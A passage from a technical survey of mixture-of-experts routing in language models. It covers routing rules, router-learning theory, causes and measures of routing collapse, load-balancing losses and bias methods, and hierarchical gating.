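$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \pi}[L_S] = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \pi}\big[\nabla L_S + L_S\, \nabla \log \pi(S)\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary fixed-set gradient. The second makes sets with a high loss less likely, so it carries information about the choice of experts. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) obtains an unbiased estimate this way from a single forward pass, and reports better results than noisy top-k and several other estimators for different numbers of experts. Such estimates can have high variance, because a high loss could mean a bad set of experts or a hard token, and a single draw isn't enough to tell which.

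### Other ways to assign tokens

So far, each token has gone to the experts with its own highest scores. Other rules use different criteria, and a small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a layer has two experts and runs an average of one expert per token. Token A scores 3 for the first expert and 2 for the second, while token B scores 2.5 and 0.

If each token goes to its highest-scoring expert, both go to expert 1 and expert 2 gets none. BASE layers, a 2021 design, instead run an auction during training that gives each expert an equal share of the tokens and maximises the total score. Because B is in the same batch, A goes to expert 2, its second-best match, and B goes to expert 1. This assignment has a total score of 4.5, while the reverse would give 3.

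In expert-choice routing, from 2022, each expert selects the tokens that score highest for it, instead of each token selecting experts. If each expert has room for one token, expert 1 takes A (3 against 2.5 for B) and expert 2 also takes A (2 against 0). No expert takes B, so it passes through the layer unchanged.

| Rule | What decides a token's experts |
|---|---|
| Tokens choose experts | The token's own scores |
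| Experts choose tokens | Its scores and those of the other tokens in the batch |
| Balanced assignment (BASE) | The same, with an equal share for each expert |
| Fixed hashing | Only which token it is |
| Fully soft mixing | Nothing, because every expert contributes |
| Routing by sequence | Its scores and those of the other tokens in the text |

Routing rules that depend on the batch create a problem when the model is in use. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) studies a relative of the BASE auction and argues that balance makes sense only in training, where a batch is a fair sample of the data. Forcing a single input to spread evenly over the experts would ignore its scores, so the model switches to plain top-k after training. Balanced assignment on its own also gives the router matrix no gradient, so the model uses it in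 only 0.1% to 1% of training steps and trains the router with ordinary softmax routing in the rest.

Hashing assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule, so the routing isn't learned and context has no influence on it. It still does surprisingly well. Dai, Dong and colleagues compared routing rules in models with one mixture-of-experts layer, using perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better). In their smaller models, hashing scored 19.25, compared with 19.20 when tokens chose their experts and 19.69 for BASE. In the larger models, the scores were 15.79, 16.21 and 15.75 respectively. Learned routing had a clearer lead over hashing in the DeepSeekMoE comparison, so the small gaps here may be partly because these models have only one such layer.

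Fully soft mixing runs every expert and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. This makes the layer smooth and gives the gate feedback on every expert, but it saves no computation. Soft MoE, a 2023 design, reduces computation by mixing tokens instead, so each expert processes only a few weighted averages of all the tokens. This is awkward for a model that generates text one token at a time, because the averages would include tokens it hasn't generated yet.

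How much soft and hard routing differ depends on the data. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) divides the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax and lets $\tau$ shrink towards zero. With $K$ experts and a gap $\Delta$ between the two highest logits, the total weight on all experts except the top one is at most $(K-1)e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. With four experts, a gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, that is about 0.00014. At low temperatures, soft and hard routing can therefore differ noticeably only on inputs whose top two logits are nearly tied, and the share of such inputs determines the difference in loss. That share depends on both the router and the data, so it can change when the data change. The proofs cover regression with squared error and one expert per input.

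Routing by sequence relaxes the rule that every token gets exactly $k$ experts. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, pool the softmax weights of all $T$ tokens in a text and keep the highest $T \cdot k$ of them, with at least one expert and at most $k+2$ for each token. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a text has two tokens, one with weights 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 and the other with 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. The four highest weights include one from the first token and three from the second, so the token with flatter scores gets more computation.

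Wen and colleagues route by sequence because tokens differ in how many experts they need. When they cut OLMoE from 8 experts per token to 4 or 6, about 60% of tokens kept nearly the same predicted probability, while about 10% changed dramatically. After fine-tuning OLMoE on five tasks, routing by sequence raised the average score from 29.7 to 31.5 with 8 experts per token, and from 14.5 to 22.0 with 2. During training, a token's allocation depends on later tokens, so for generation they use a version that compares each new token only with earlier ones and cannot revise earlier allocations.

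### What theory shows a router can learn

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* that the router can learn sensible routing even though it sees so little of the alternatives. Their proof applies to data they designed for the purpose.

In the problem Chen and colleagues study, each input belongs to one of $K$ clusters and consists of several patches, which are vectors of length $d$. One patch carries the label as a plus or minus sign on a signal direction specific to the cluster. A second patch identifies the cluster. A third is a decoy, which has the signal direction of a different cluster and a random sign. The remaining patches are random noise. All the signal directions are orthogonal. Without knowing the cluster, a network cannot distinguish the real signal from the decoy. Chen and colleagues prove that when the two are equally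 strong, any model that applies one function to every patch and adds up the results gets at least one input in eight wrong.

The mixture in this analysis uses small nonlinear convolutional networks as experts and runs one per input. The router starts at zero, and random noise is added to its scores. With enough training data (in proportion to $d$) and somewhat more experts than clusters, training almost certainly reaches zero training error and nearly zero test error. The experts divide into $K$ groups, each good at one cluster, and the router sends each input to the right group.

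The proof depends on the experts specializing before the router learns to favor any of them. At first the router's scores are so small that noise determines the routing, and every expert sees a nearly uniform mix of inputs. The experts still drift apart because each one's random starting weights happen to align best with one cluster's signal, and training amplifies that alignment. The router then learns which cluster mark goes with which experts. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves a similar result with the same two stages, where the router needs only a single large training step.

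Simulations matched the theory. With 4 clusters and 8 experts, the mixture reached 99.5% accuracy, against 79.5% for a single nonlinear network. In one run that reached 100%, four experts each received inputs from exactly one cluster and the other four received none. On real images, the benefit depended on the task. Mixtures of ResNet18 networks did no better than a single one at naming objects in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs (95.3% against 95.5%). At detecting whether an image had been rotated, where the object classes act as hidden clusters, they scored 92.6% against 88.2%.

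The assumptions limit what the theorem implies for language models. The clusters are clean, the experts are not transformer blocks, and the experts' updates use a normalised gradient, so an expert with few inputs learns as fast as one with many. Most importantly, the theorem covers test error only on inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not apply to an input from a new cluster. In this setup, the mark of a new cluster would be at right angles to all the old ones, so it should add almost nothing to any expert's score, and the noise and decoy patches would largely determine the route. This is an inference from the construction, and Chen and colleagues do not examine the case.

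### When routing settles

In large models, routing seems to settle early, although the evidence is more mixed than later papers suggest. Yoon and colleagues cite *StableMoE* for early stabilisation, but *StableMoE* reports the opposite problem, that many tokens keep changing experts late in training. In a model with a BASE layer, 40.9% of validation tokens had not reached their final expert after 20% of training, 29.1% still changed experts after the halfway point, and 15.4% did so after 80%. Each change wastes some training, because the token has been updating an expert that it will not ultimately use. Part of this movement may come from BASE's auction, which makes each token's expert depend on the other tokens in its batch.

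Routing looks steadier in newer models. *Ban&Pick* (2025) cites developers' figures showing that about 60% of routing decisions in OLMoE had settled after 1% of pre-training, and about 80% in OpenMoE had settled after 40%. The percentages are not directly comparable because the models use different routing rules and the studies use different measures. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also finds that routing "ossifies early in training". Repeating the training data strengthens this effect, up to about 16 to 32 repetitions.

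*Ban&Pick* argues that the router settles on its decisions before the experts are well trained. This is consistent with the gradient's ability to refine an existing routing pattern but not replace it with a better one. But an early pattern need not be bad, since the experts spend the rest of training adapting to the tokens they get.

The results of Dai, Dong and colleagues support the second reading, at least for familiar text. Their method trains the router for the first 10% of steps, copies its decisions into a small separate router, and freezes that router for the remaining 90%. The small router uses only the token's word embedding, so it is in effect a learned version of hashing. The method's perplexity was 18.93 in the smaller models and 15.59 in the larger ones, better than any of the three rules compared above, so keeping the routing consistent apparently helped more than continuing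 to train the router.

### Routers and experts grow alike

Why should a router that settled early match its experts so well? Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, find an answer in the gradients. When a token with hidden state $h$ goes to expert $i$, the language-modelling loss gives router row $r_i$ a gradient equal to some number times $h$. The expert's first matrices multiply $h$ too, so each of their rows also gets a gradient equal to some number times $h$:

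$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i\, h, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = \delta_{i,k}\, h$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th row of one of those matrices, and $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. Over training, the router row and the expert's input weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states of the tokens that expert $i$ has received. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling. It makes alignment likely but does not guarantee it, because the coefficients in the sums differ and because AdamW, the usual training algorithm, rescales each coordinate of the update.

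They checked for it in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. Among the experts that ran, a higher router score went with a stronger response from the expert's first matrices in all three models. In OLMoE, chosen experts also responded more strongly than unchosen ones in all 16 layers, for both of the matrices that read the hidden state. In each of the other two models, this clearly held for only one of the two matrices.

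Ahrac and colleagues tested whether the shared direction matters for prediction in OLMoE. One layer at a time, they removed the component along each chosen expert's router row from that expert's input, keeping the choice of experts and their weights fixed. As controls, they removed 32 other directions drawn from the same expert's weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control. So the direction that the router uses to pick an expert also carries information that the expert uses.

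A common balancing loss weakens the coupling because its updates mix every token's hidden state into every router row. The loss made router rows nearly three times as similar to one another in models with about a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 64 routed experts per layer and 6 of them active for each token.

If router rows are mostly summaries of past tokens, a plain average should do much of their work. Ahrac and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned router in the same 1-billion-parameter design with a running average, or centroid, of the hidden states each expert had received:

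$$c_i \leftarrow 0.99\, c_i + 0.01\, \bar{h}_i$$

where $\bar{h}_i$ is the mean hidden state of the tokens that expert $i$ has just processed. Each token goes to the experts whose centroids point in the most similar direction, with a small adjustment to keep the load even. This router has no trainable weights, yet training perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40, or 2.6%. Ahrac and colleagues tried only this one design, so the gap could be different in larger models.

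The gap vanished on the most frequent tokens, but on the rarest tenth the centroid router's loss was 0.061 higher. The gap was also 2.7 times as large for tokens near the boundary where routing switches from one expert to another as for tokens far from it. A mean describes typical members of a group well and unusual ones poorly, so whatever the learned router captures beyond the mean matters most on uncommon text, where it also has the fewest training examples.

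## Why do routers collapse onto a few experts in training, and what prevents it?

Without some form of balancing, a router in training tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The cause is a feedback loop:

1. Weights start out random, so by chance one expert scores slightly higher than the others on many tokens and runs on more of them.
2. Experts that don't run get no gradient, so the favoured expert learns from more text than the rest.
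3. Its outputs improve. Where they would lower the loss more than the current mixture does, gradient descent raises its score.
4. The higher score brings it more tokens, and the loop repeats.

In the extreme case, a layer sends every token to the same 8 of its 128 experts, so it acts like a small dense block while storing 120 experts that never run.

The optimiser affects how strong the loop is. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, found a correlation of 0.38 between the size of an expert's weight update and the number of tokens it received when training with AdamW. AdamW divides the averaged gradient by its recent typical size, so an expert with few tokens and a noisy gradient tends to take smaller steps. Most leading open mixture-of-experts models of 2026 instead use Muon, which rescales each matrix's update to have about the same strength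 in every direction. The update then has about the same size however many tokens the expert received, and the correlation fell to 0.02.

### How even is the load before training?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, argue that the load at random initialisation depends on the hidden states that enter the router. Write $c$ for the average hidden state in a batch and $w_i$ for expert $i$'s router row. The logit for token $n$ then splits into two parts:

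$$w_i \cdot h_n = w_i \cdot c + w_i \cdot (h_n - c)$$

The first part is the same for every token. Suppose it is 1.0 for one expert and 0 for another, while the second part stays between -0.3 and 0.3. The first expert then outranks the second on every token. If hidden states are diverse, the second part dominates and tokens spread across experts. If they all point in roughly the same direction, the router is collapsed before training starts.

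In deep transformers, the hidden states of different tokens tend to become alike. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that multiplying what each of the $L$ layers adds by $1/\sqrt{L}$ improves the balance of tokens across experts at initialisation. They also found that Muon preserves this balance better than AdamW during training. According to Hernanz, they compared the two optimisers using one random seed and a 500-million-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

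Hernanz's results agree with this on average, but not in the first mixture-of-experts layer. The models had 32 experts, with 4 active per token. Without any balancing method, Muon kept the average load across layers more even than AdamW did. Early in training, however, that layer's busiest expert received 7.7 to 7.9 times its fair share under Muon, close to the maximum of 8, which occurs when the same four experts take every token. In runs with a balancing method, the average cosine similarity between the inputs to that layer's router was about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW, so the inputs under Muon shared a direction. Hernanz could not explain why. The effect appeared only when Muon trained the attention, the experts and the dense block together.

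### Why a neglected expert recovers slowly

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses a simplified layer that runs every expert and adjusts its softmax weights to bring the output close to a target.

Suppose three experts return (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.3, −0.5). Every weighted average of the outputs lies in the triangle they form. The point in it nearest the target is (0.3, 0), which is 70% expert 1, 30% expert 2 and none of expert 3. Xu and colleagues prove that expert 3's weight tends to zero once the loss is lower than at every suboptimal point where training could stall.

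If the experts' outputs are fixed, dropping expert 3 is the best solution. But expert 3 could have learned a better output, and its gradient is proportional to its routing weight, so it learns more slowly the less the router uses it. In a version of the model where the experts also learn, every expert ends up with some weight. However, if the experts learn much more slowly than the router, the weight can stay concentrated for a long time before that happens.

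With two experts, the neglected expert's weight $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is its advantage over the other expert. A small $p$ slows recovery in two ways: it shrinks the gradient on the expert's score, and it shrinks the effect of any change in that score on the weight. For the same advantage, $p$ grows about 640 times more slowly at 0.01 than at 0.5. The time to recover from a small starting weight $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

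With three or more experts, a neglected expert can recover much faster. If training pushes down hardest on the experts with the largest weights, the neglected expert's weight rises as theirs fall, and its recovery time grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A starting weight ten times smaller then adds a fixed delay instead of making recovery take ten times as long.

Real top-k layers are harsher than this model because an expert below the cutoff usually gets no gradient from that token. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers with eight experts per layer, two active per token and no balancing method. They pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.005 and 0.04 and measured how long it took to return to 0.05. Recovery took 796 steps on average, counting cases that had not recovered by step 1,024 as 1,024.

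Paired runs removed the difference between a neglected expert's router gradient and a rival's on the kind of text where the neglected expert had been used most. Recovery then took 44 steps longer on average (95% confidence interval 31 to 58). The neglected expert's gradient advantage therefore speeds its recovery, as the theory predicts, but recovery was slow even with it.

### Four failures under one name

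Papers use "collapse" for at least four problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The first is uneven load, which is what "routing collapse" means here. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, measure it by the maximal violation, or MaxVio:

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i \text{Load}_i - \text{mean load}}{\text{mean load}}$$

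If four experts receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the tokens, MaxVio is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 1.8. Large models still develop this kind of imbalance. Hernanz reports that in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, while the ratio for the median layer stayed near 1.2. In preliminary runs of another model, Laguna M.1, experts collapsed in the first three mixture-of-experts layers, one layer after another, until training diverged.

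Another problem is that things which should differ become alike. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, show how this can happen to hidden states. Part of the gradient on a hidden state passes through the router scores, and that part is always a weighted sum of router rows:

$$\big(\nabla_h L\big)_{\text{routing}} = \sum_j c_j\, w_j$$

where each $c_j$ is a single number. Training therefore pulls hidden states towards combinations of the router rows, and pulls tokens that go to the same expert towards one another. With 32 experts and hidden states of length 768, as in their model, those combinations fill only 32 of the 768 dimensions. This shows a tendency and no more, because the rest of the gradient has no such limit.

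To counter this, Chi and colleagues reduce the hidden state to 16 numbers for routing and compare only the directions of vectors. Perplexity on a multilingual word-prediction task fell from 19.02 to 18.72, compared with 23.51 for a dense model.

The experts can also become interchangeable, which Li, Jin and colleagues call under-specialisation. They trained models of about 50 billion parameters with 512 experts per layer and found the problem mostly in early layers. There the router gave its first and eighth choices nearly equal scores, so the eight chosen experts were hardly better suited to the token than the next few candidates. This can happen even when every expert receives the same number of tokens.

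A third failure is that experts' weights shrink to almost nothing. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this in a 60-billion-parameter model with 768 experts per layer, 8 of them active per token. In the lower layers, the experts' weights shrank to less than a tenth of their starting size. Training loss, validation loss and load all looked normal, yet switching off every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality.

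The cause was partly numerical. AdamW divides each averaged gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, which prevents division by zero. If the typical size is $10^{-9}$, the constant dominates the sum and shrinks the step to one eleventh of its usual size, but it doesn't reduce weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

Finally, the mixing weights can concentrate on a few experts while the token counts stay even. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token. If four tokens go to the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4), each expert runs twice and MaxVio is 0. But if experts 1 and 4 always get a weight of 0.9, their weights total 1.8 each, while those of experts 2 and 3 total 0.2 each. MaxVio computed on these totals is 0.8. Li and colleagues also track MaxVio on the weight totals, and found that later layers were more prone to this concentration.

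High router confidence on single tokens isn't necessarily a problem. If the router assigns a probability of 0.9 to one expert for each token, but different tokens go to different experts, all the experts still learn.

### A loss that penalises uneven load

The standard remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it as

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

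where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the token assignments in a batch and $P_i$ is the average softmax probability the router gives it. With four experts, one per token and an even spread, the loss is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert takes every token with an average probability of 0.7, it is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The share $f_i$ is a count and has no gradient, so training can reduce the loss only by lowering $P_i$, and it pushes hardest on the busiest experts.

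In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used a penalty equal to the variance of the experts' estimated loads divided by the squared mean load. With four experts, it ranges from 0 when the load is even to 3 when one expert takes everything. They also needed a roughly even load at the start of training, because the penalty takes time to work and an overloaded expert could run out of memory.

The loss is a poor guide to some states of the layer, as a few cases with four experts and one expert per token show:

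| State of the layer | MaxVio | $L_{\text{bal}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Even load | 0 | 1 |
| One expert takes every token, average probability 0.70 | 3 | 2.8 |
| One expert takes every token, average probability 0.26 | 3 | 1.04 |
| Even load, but all experts' weights have shrunk to almost nothing | 0 | 1 |

In the third case, the router's probabilities are almost equal but always favour the same expert. The load has collapsed completely, but the loss is barely above its value for an even load. The last case looks perfect on both measures.

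The load-balancing loss also conflicts with the language-modelling objective. When Wang, Gao and colleagues varied its coefficient from 0 to 0.01, small values let the load collapse onto a few experts, and large ones clearly worsened the model's predictions. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, found that the loss often made experts overlap and routing too uniform, which hurt performance in post-training.

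### Capacity limits and the z-loss

Systems that cap an expert's tokens set the limit as a multiple of its fair share of a batch of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{capacity} = c \cdot \frac{kT}{N}$$

The factor $c$ is usually a little above 1. In the earlier example, where each of 8,192 tokens goes to 2 of 96 experts, the fair share is 171 tokens per expert, and $c = 1.25$ gives a cap of 213.

The cap on tokens per expert prevents hardware overload, but it doesn't stop the router from favouring the same expert. That expert stays full, and the tokens dropped beyond the cap don't train the neglected experts. Whether a token reaches its chosen expert also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Falke and colleagues found that stricter caps reduced specialisation and that the harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialised experts.

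The z-loss, which Zoph and colleagues introduced in 2022, penalises router logits that drift far from zero:

$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{t,j}}\Big)^2$$

The logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 from the earlier example have a penalty of 2.45² ≈ 6.0. Subtracting 2.45 from each logit brings the penalty to zero and leaves the routing unchanged. Logits of 0, −20, −20 and −20, which give one expert practically all the weight, also have a penalty of about zero.

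The z-loss is meant to prevent the rounding errors that very large logits cause in low-precision arithmetic. It doesn't measure balance, but Li and colleagues argue that developers often mistake it for a balancing tool. In their models, a large z-loss coefficient caused severe collapse in the last layer, although it happened to help the early layers, where the experts were too interchangeable.

### A bias instead of a loss

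Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed a method that adds no gradient. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero and counts only when the layer selects experts:

$$S = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } s_i + b_i, \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\text{mean load} - \text{Load}_i)$$

After each batch, the bias of an overloaded expert falls by $u$ and that of an underloaded one rises by $u$. The mixing weights still use the unbiased scores $s_i$. Compared with a balancing loss, the method with $u = 0.001$ lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a 1-billion-parameter model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in a 3-billion-parameter model. MaxVio fell from 0.72 to 0.04 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the larger one. Setting $u$ to 0.0001 corrected imbalances too slowly early in training, and setting it to 0.01 made the load fluctuate later on.

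The update uses only past batches, so it gives a token no information about the text that follows. Expert-choice routing can leak that information. For a model with 9 expert-choice layers, 16 experts and an average of 2 experts per token, Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that the assignments could leak about 50 bits per token. That is enough to identify the next word, so a model could learn to use the leak in training instead of predicting the word.

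The method balances load well at large scale. In the four largest mixtures that Sarkar and colleagues trained, the number of experts receiving less than 5% of their fair share fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there. Many leading open models of 2026 now use the bias, and some combine it with a small balancing loss. Hernanz lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 among the models that use both.

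The bias evens out the load without removing the router's preference. If every token gives one expert a score 0.1 higher than another, the two biases have to move 0.1 apart, which takes at least 50 steps if each moves 0.001 per step. Under Muon, the shared direction in the first mixture-of-experts layer created such preferences faster than the bias could cancel them. Soon after the learning rate peaked, the busiest expert in that layer averaged four to seven times its fair share. A balancing loss acts on the preference directly. Hernanz cites a proof that, in a simplified router, this loss makes a shared direction add the same amount to every logit.

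A large bias can also outweigh the router's ranking of experts. Jin and colleagues found that in some layers of Kimi K3, the bias overrode the router's top choice for more than 70% of tokens. It sometimes promoted experts the router had ranked below 400th.

### Balancing over how many tokens?

Both methods measure expert load, and the result depends on which tokens they count. Large models train on many GPUs, each with a few sequences that often come from one source. Common training software computes the balancing loss separately on each GPU.

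Suppose one GPU holds code and another holds prose, and a layer with four experts sends all code to experts 1 and 2 and all prose to experts 3 and 4, with probabilities split evenly within each pair. Over both GPUs, the load is even and the load-balancing loss is 1. On either GPU alone, the loss is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. Computing the loss locally therefore penalises experts for sensibly specialising by type of text.

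Qiu and colleagues fixed this by sharing the counts $f_i$ between GPUs before computing the loss. The table compares the two methods on held-out text and on GSM8K, a test of school math problems.

| Total parameters | Sequences counted | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15B | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43B | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

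Counting more tokens also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which could explain the gain. Qiu and colleagues tested this by counting only as many tokens as a single GPU holds, but drawing them at random from the whole batch. This gave a perplexity of 8.041, close to 8.038 for the full count and better than 8.167 for the local loss, so the gain came from the variety of the tokens rather than their number. Weakening the local loss did not close its gap with the full count.

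Perplexity was lower when the global count was introduced earlier. It was 7.383 with local balancing throughout, 7.283 with a switch to the global count after a tenth of training, and 7.199 with the global count from the start. The global count slowed training of the 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8%, because the load on individual GPUs became less even. Adding a very weak local loss cut the slowdown to 2.6%.

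The same issue affects the comparison between the bias and the loss. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, the two methods had similar perplexity when both used the global count (8.080 for the bias, 8.038 for the loss), so the reported advantage of the bias may come partly from counting over more tokens.

Falke and colleagues built a test in which the right routing is roughly known. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, with 32 experts and 4 active per token, so that each language could have four experts of its own. For comparison, they sent the half of the tokens most clearly tied to one language to that language's experts and left the rest to the router. This partly fixed routing beat every learned router they tried. They measured specialisation as the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts.

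Across 98 configurations, when load was balanced over a single sequence, a more even load meant less specialisation. Balancing over more sequences improved both, and the choice between four balancing methods made little difference. The benefit of using more sequences held in models with 9.6 billion total parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary mixed data. These models all used about 96% of their capacity by the measure described earlier, but those that balanced over 64 sequences had a clearly lower loss than those that balanced over 4. The largest gains were on specialised text such as mathematics.

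The eight languages were equally common, so experts could specialise and still carry equal loads. Ordinary data is less evenly divided. If 8 of OLMoE's 64 experts handled only code, which is about 2.5% of the model's training data, each would receive about 0.3% of the assignments, a fifth of its fair share of 1.6%. Even a global balancing method would push other text onto them. This arithmetic suggests that balancing works against reserving experts for rare kinds of input, though none of these studies tested it. *ϕ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), by contrast, treats even use over the whole data distribution as the true goal. It criticises older methods for relying on biased batch counts and reports better results than both the loss and the bias.

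### Does curing collapse improve results?

Overloading a few experts sometimes has little effect on the loss. Hernanz removed the overload in the first mixture-of-experts layer by subtracting the batch average from the router's input, and the loss changed by less than 0.003 over the first 3,000 steps. Muon also reached a loss 0.078 lower than AdamW in the main comparison, despite worse balance in that layer. These models had at most 108 million active parameters and no capacity limit. In a larger system, the same overload would slow training or drop tokens.

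Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, found a similar disconnect between balance and accuracy in a small model that recognises emotions from text, speech and motion capture. Its output stage had seven experts and no balancing method. Letting the three kinds of input exchange information before they reached the router raised the effective number of experts from 1.88 to 3.25. This number is the exponential of the entropy of the router's weights, and it equals 7 when all the weights are equal. Accuracy went from 66.5% to 67.8%, well within the variation between runs ($p = 0.646$). The most collapsed run had the highest accuracy in its group.

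This is limited evidence that collapse is harmless. The study used 3,838 training examples and six runs per condition, which is enough to rule out a gain of more than about seven points but not a gain of a few points. The effective number of experts is computed for each input and then averaged, so it measures the router's confidence more than how load is spread across experts. In one run, however, two experts did receive 99% of the test inputs. The study's proposed explanation is that the experts had not learned complementary skills, in which case spreading inputs over more of them would not help.

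In large models too, experts can look healthy without being useful. Jin and colleagues found that switching to Muon, or lowering AdamW's constant to $10^{-12}$, kept experts' weights from shrinking, but scores on downstream tasks did not improve accordingly. They attribute the problem to the first few thousand training steps. If later layers learn to manage without a lower layer's experts during that period, those experts get almost no useful gradient afterwards.

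To prevent this, they added a temporary loss that made the first mixture-of-experts layer predict the next token directly from its own output. Later layers cannot reduce that loss, so that layer's experts have to become useful. In a 180-billion-parameter model, they applied it for only 4,000 of 135,000 steps. The loss prevented the shrinkage, improved validation loss and load balance, and raised scores by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. They deliberately made their models sparser than most so the failure would be easier to study, but they also found collapsed layers in released models, including Qwen3.5 and MiMo-v2.5-pro.

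## What changes when gates are arranged in a hierarchy?

A flat router compares all of a layer's experts in one step. A hierarchical gate first makes a broad choice, such as a group of experts, and then a finer choice within it. Hierarchical gating is almost as old as the mixture of experts.

### The original tree

Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, arranged a whole model as a tree, and published a journal version in 1994. The experts sit at the leaves, and a gate sits at every branching point. In a two-level tree, the top gate gives branch $i$ a weight $g_i$, and the gate on that branch gives its expert $j$ a weight $g_{j|i}$. Each gate is a softmax over linear functions of the input. With $o_{ij}$ for an expert's output, the tree returns

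$$y = \sum_i g_i \sum_j g_{j|i}\, o_{ij}$$

In a hierarchy of gates, an expert's weight is the product of the gate values on the path from the root to its leaf. A deeper tree multiplies more factors, but the experts' weights still sum to one.

Every expert runs on every input, as in the 1991 mixture. Jordan and Jacobs had a statistical reason for this. The decision-tree methods of the time divided the input space into regions with hard edges and fitted a simple surface in each, so each fit used fewer data points. With soft gates, a point near an edge trains the experts on both sides. If the gate's weight vectors for two branches differ a lot, the split is nearly hard, and if they are equal, each branch gets half the weight everywhere.

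### Training by expectation-maximisation

If every example came with a label for the expert that should handle it, each expert would need only an ordinary regression on its own examples, and each gate would be an ordinary classifier. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the missing labels, fits the model to the estimates, and repeats.

The first step uses the right answer $y$ for each training input. If $P_{ij}(y)$ is the probability that expert $ij$ gives to that answer, the expert's share of responsibility for the example is

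$$h_{ij} = \frac{g_i\, g_{j|i}\, P_{ij}(y)}{\sum_{k,l} g_k\, g_{l|k}\, P_{kl}(y)}$$

The second step refits each expert with its examples weighted by $h_{ij}$. It also refits the top gate to predict each branch's total responsibility $h_i$, and each lower gate to predict how that total divides within its branch. A round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the training data, but EM may stop at a local optimum.

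Jordan and Jacobs tested the method on a simulated four-joint robot arm, predicting the joints' accelerations from their positions, speeds and torques. A tree with 16 linear experts and 15 gates reached a relative error of 0.10 after 35 passes through the data, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. An ordinary network with about as many parameters reached 0.09 after 5,500 passes, not counting five of its ten runs, which failed to converge. As in the 1991 vowel experiment, the mixture learned much faster but was no more accurate. The test data came from the same simulation as the training data.

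A tree can also fail in a way that a flat mixture can't. Jordan and Jacobs noted that a gate high in the tree can "pinch off" a branch and make all the parameters below it useless. When they train by gradient descent instead of EM, the update to a lower gate is proportional to its branch's responsibility $h_i$, so if $h_i$ is close to zero, the whole branch stops learning. This is the feedback loop behind routing collapse, acting on a group of experts at once. They also saw the upper splits form earlier than the lower ones, which suggests that a poor early split at the top could shape everything beneath it.

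### Choosing a group, or taking some experts from every group

In a transformer layer, the same idea usually takes the form

$$p(e \mid x) = p(g \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, g)$$

where $g$ is the group that contains expert $e$. A group is often the set of experts stored on one GPU or one machine, because moving tokens between machines is slow.

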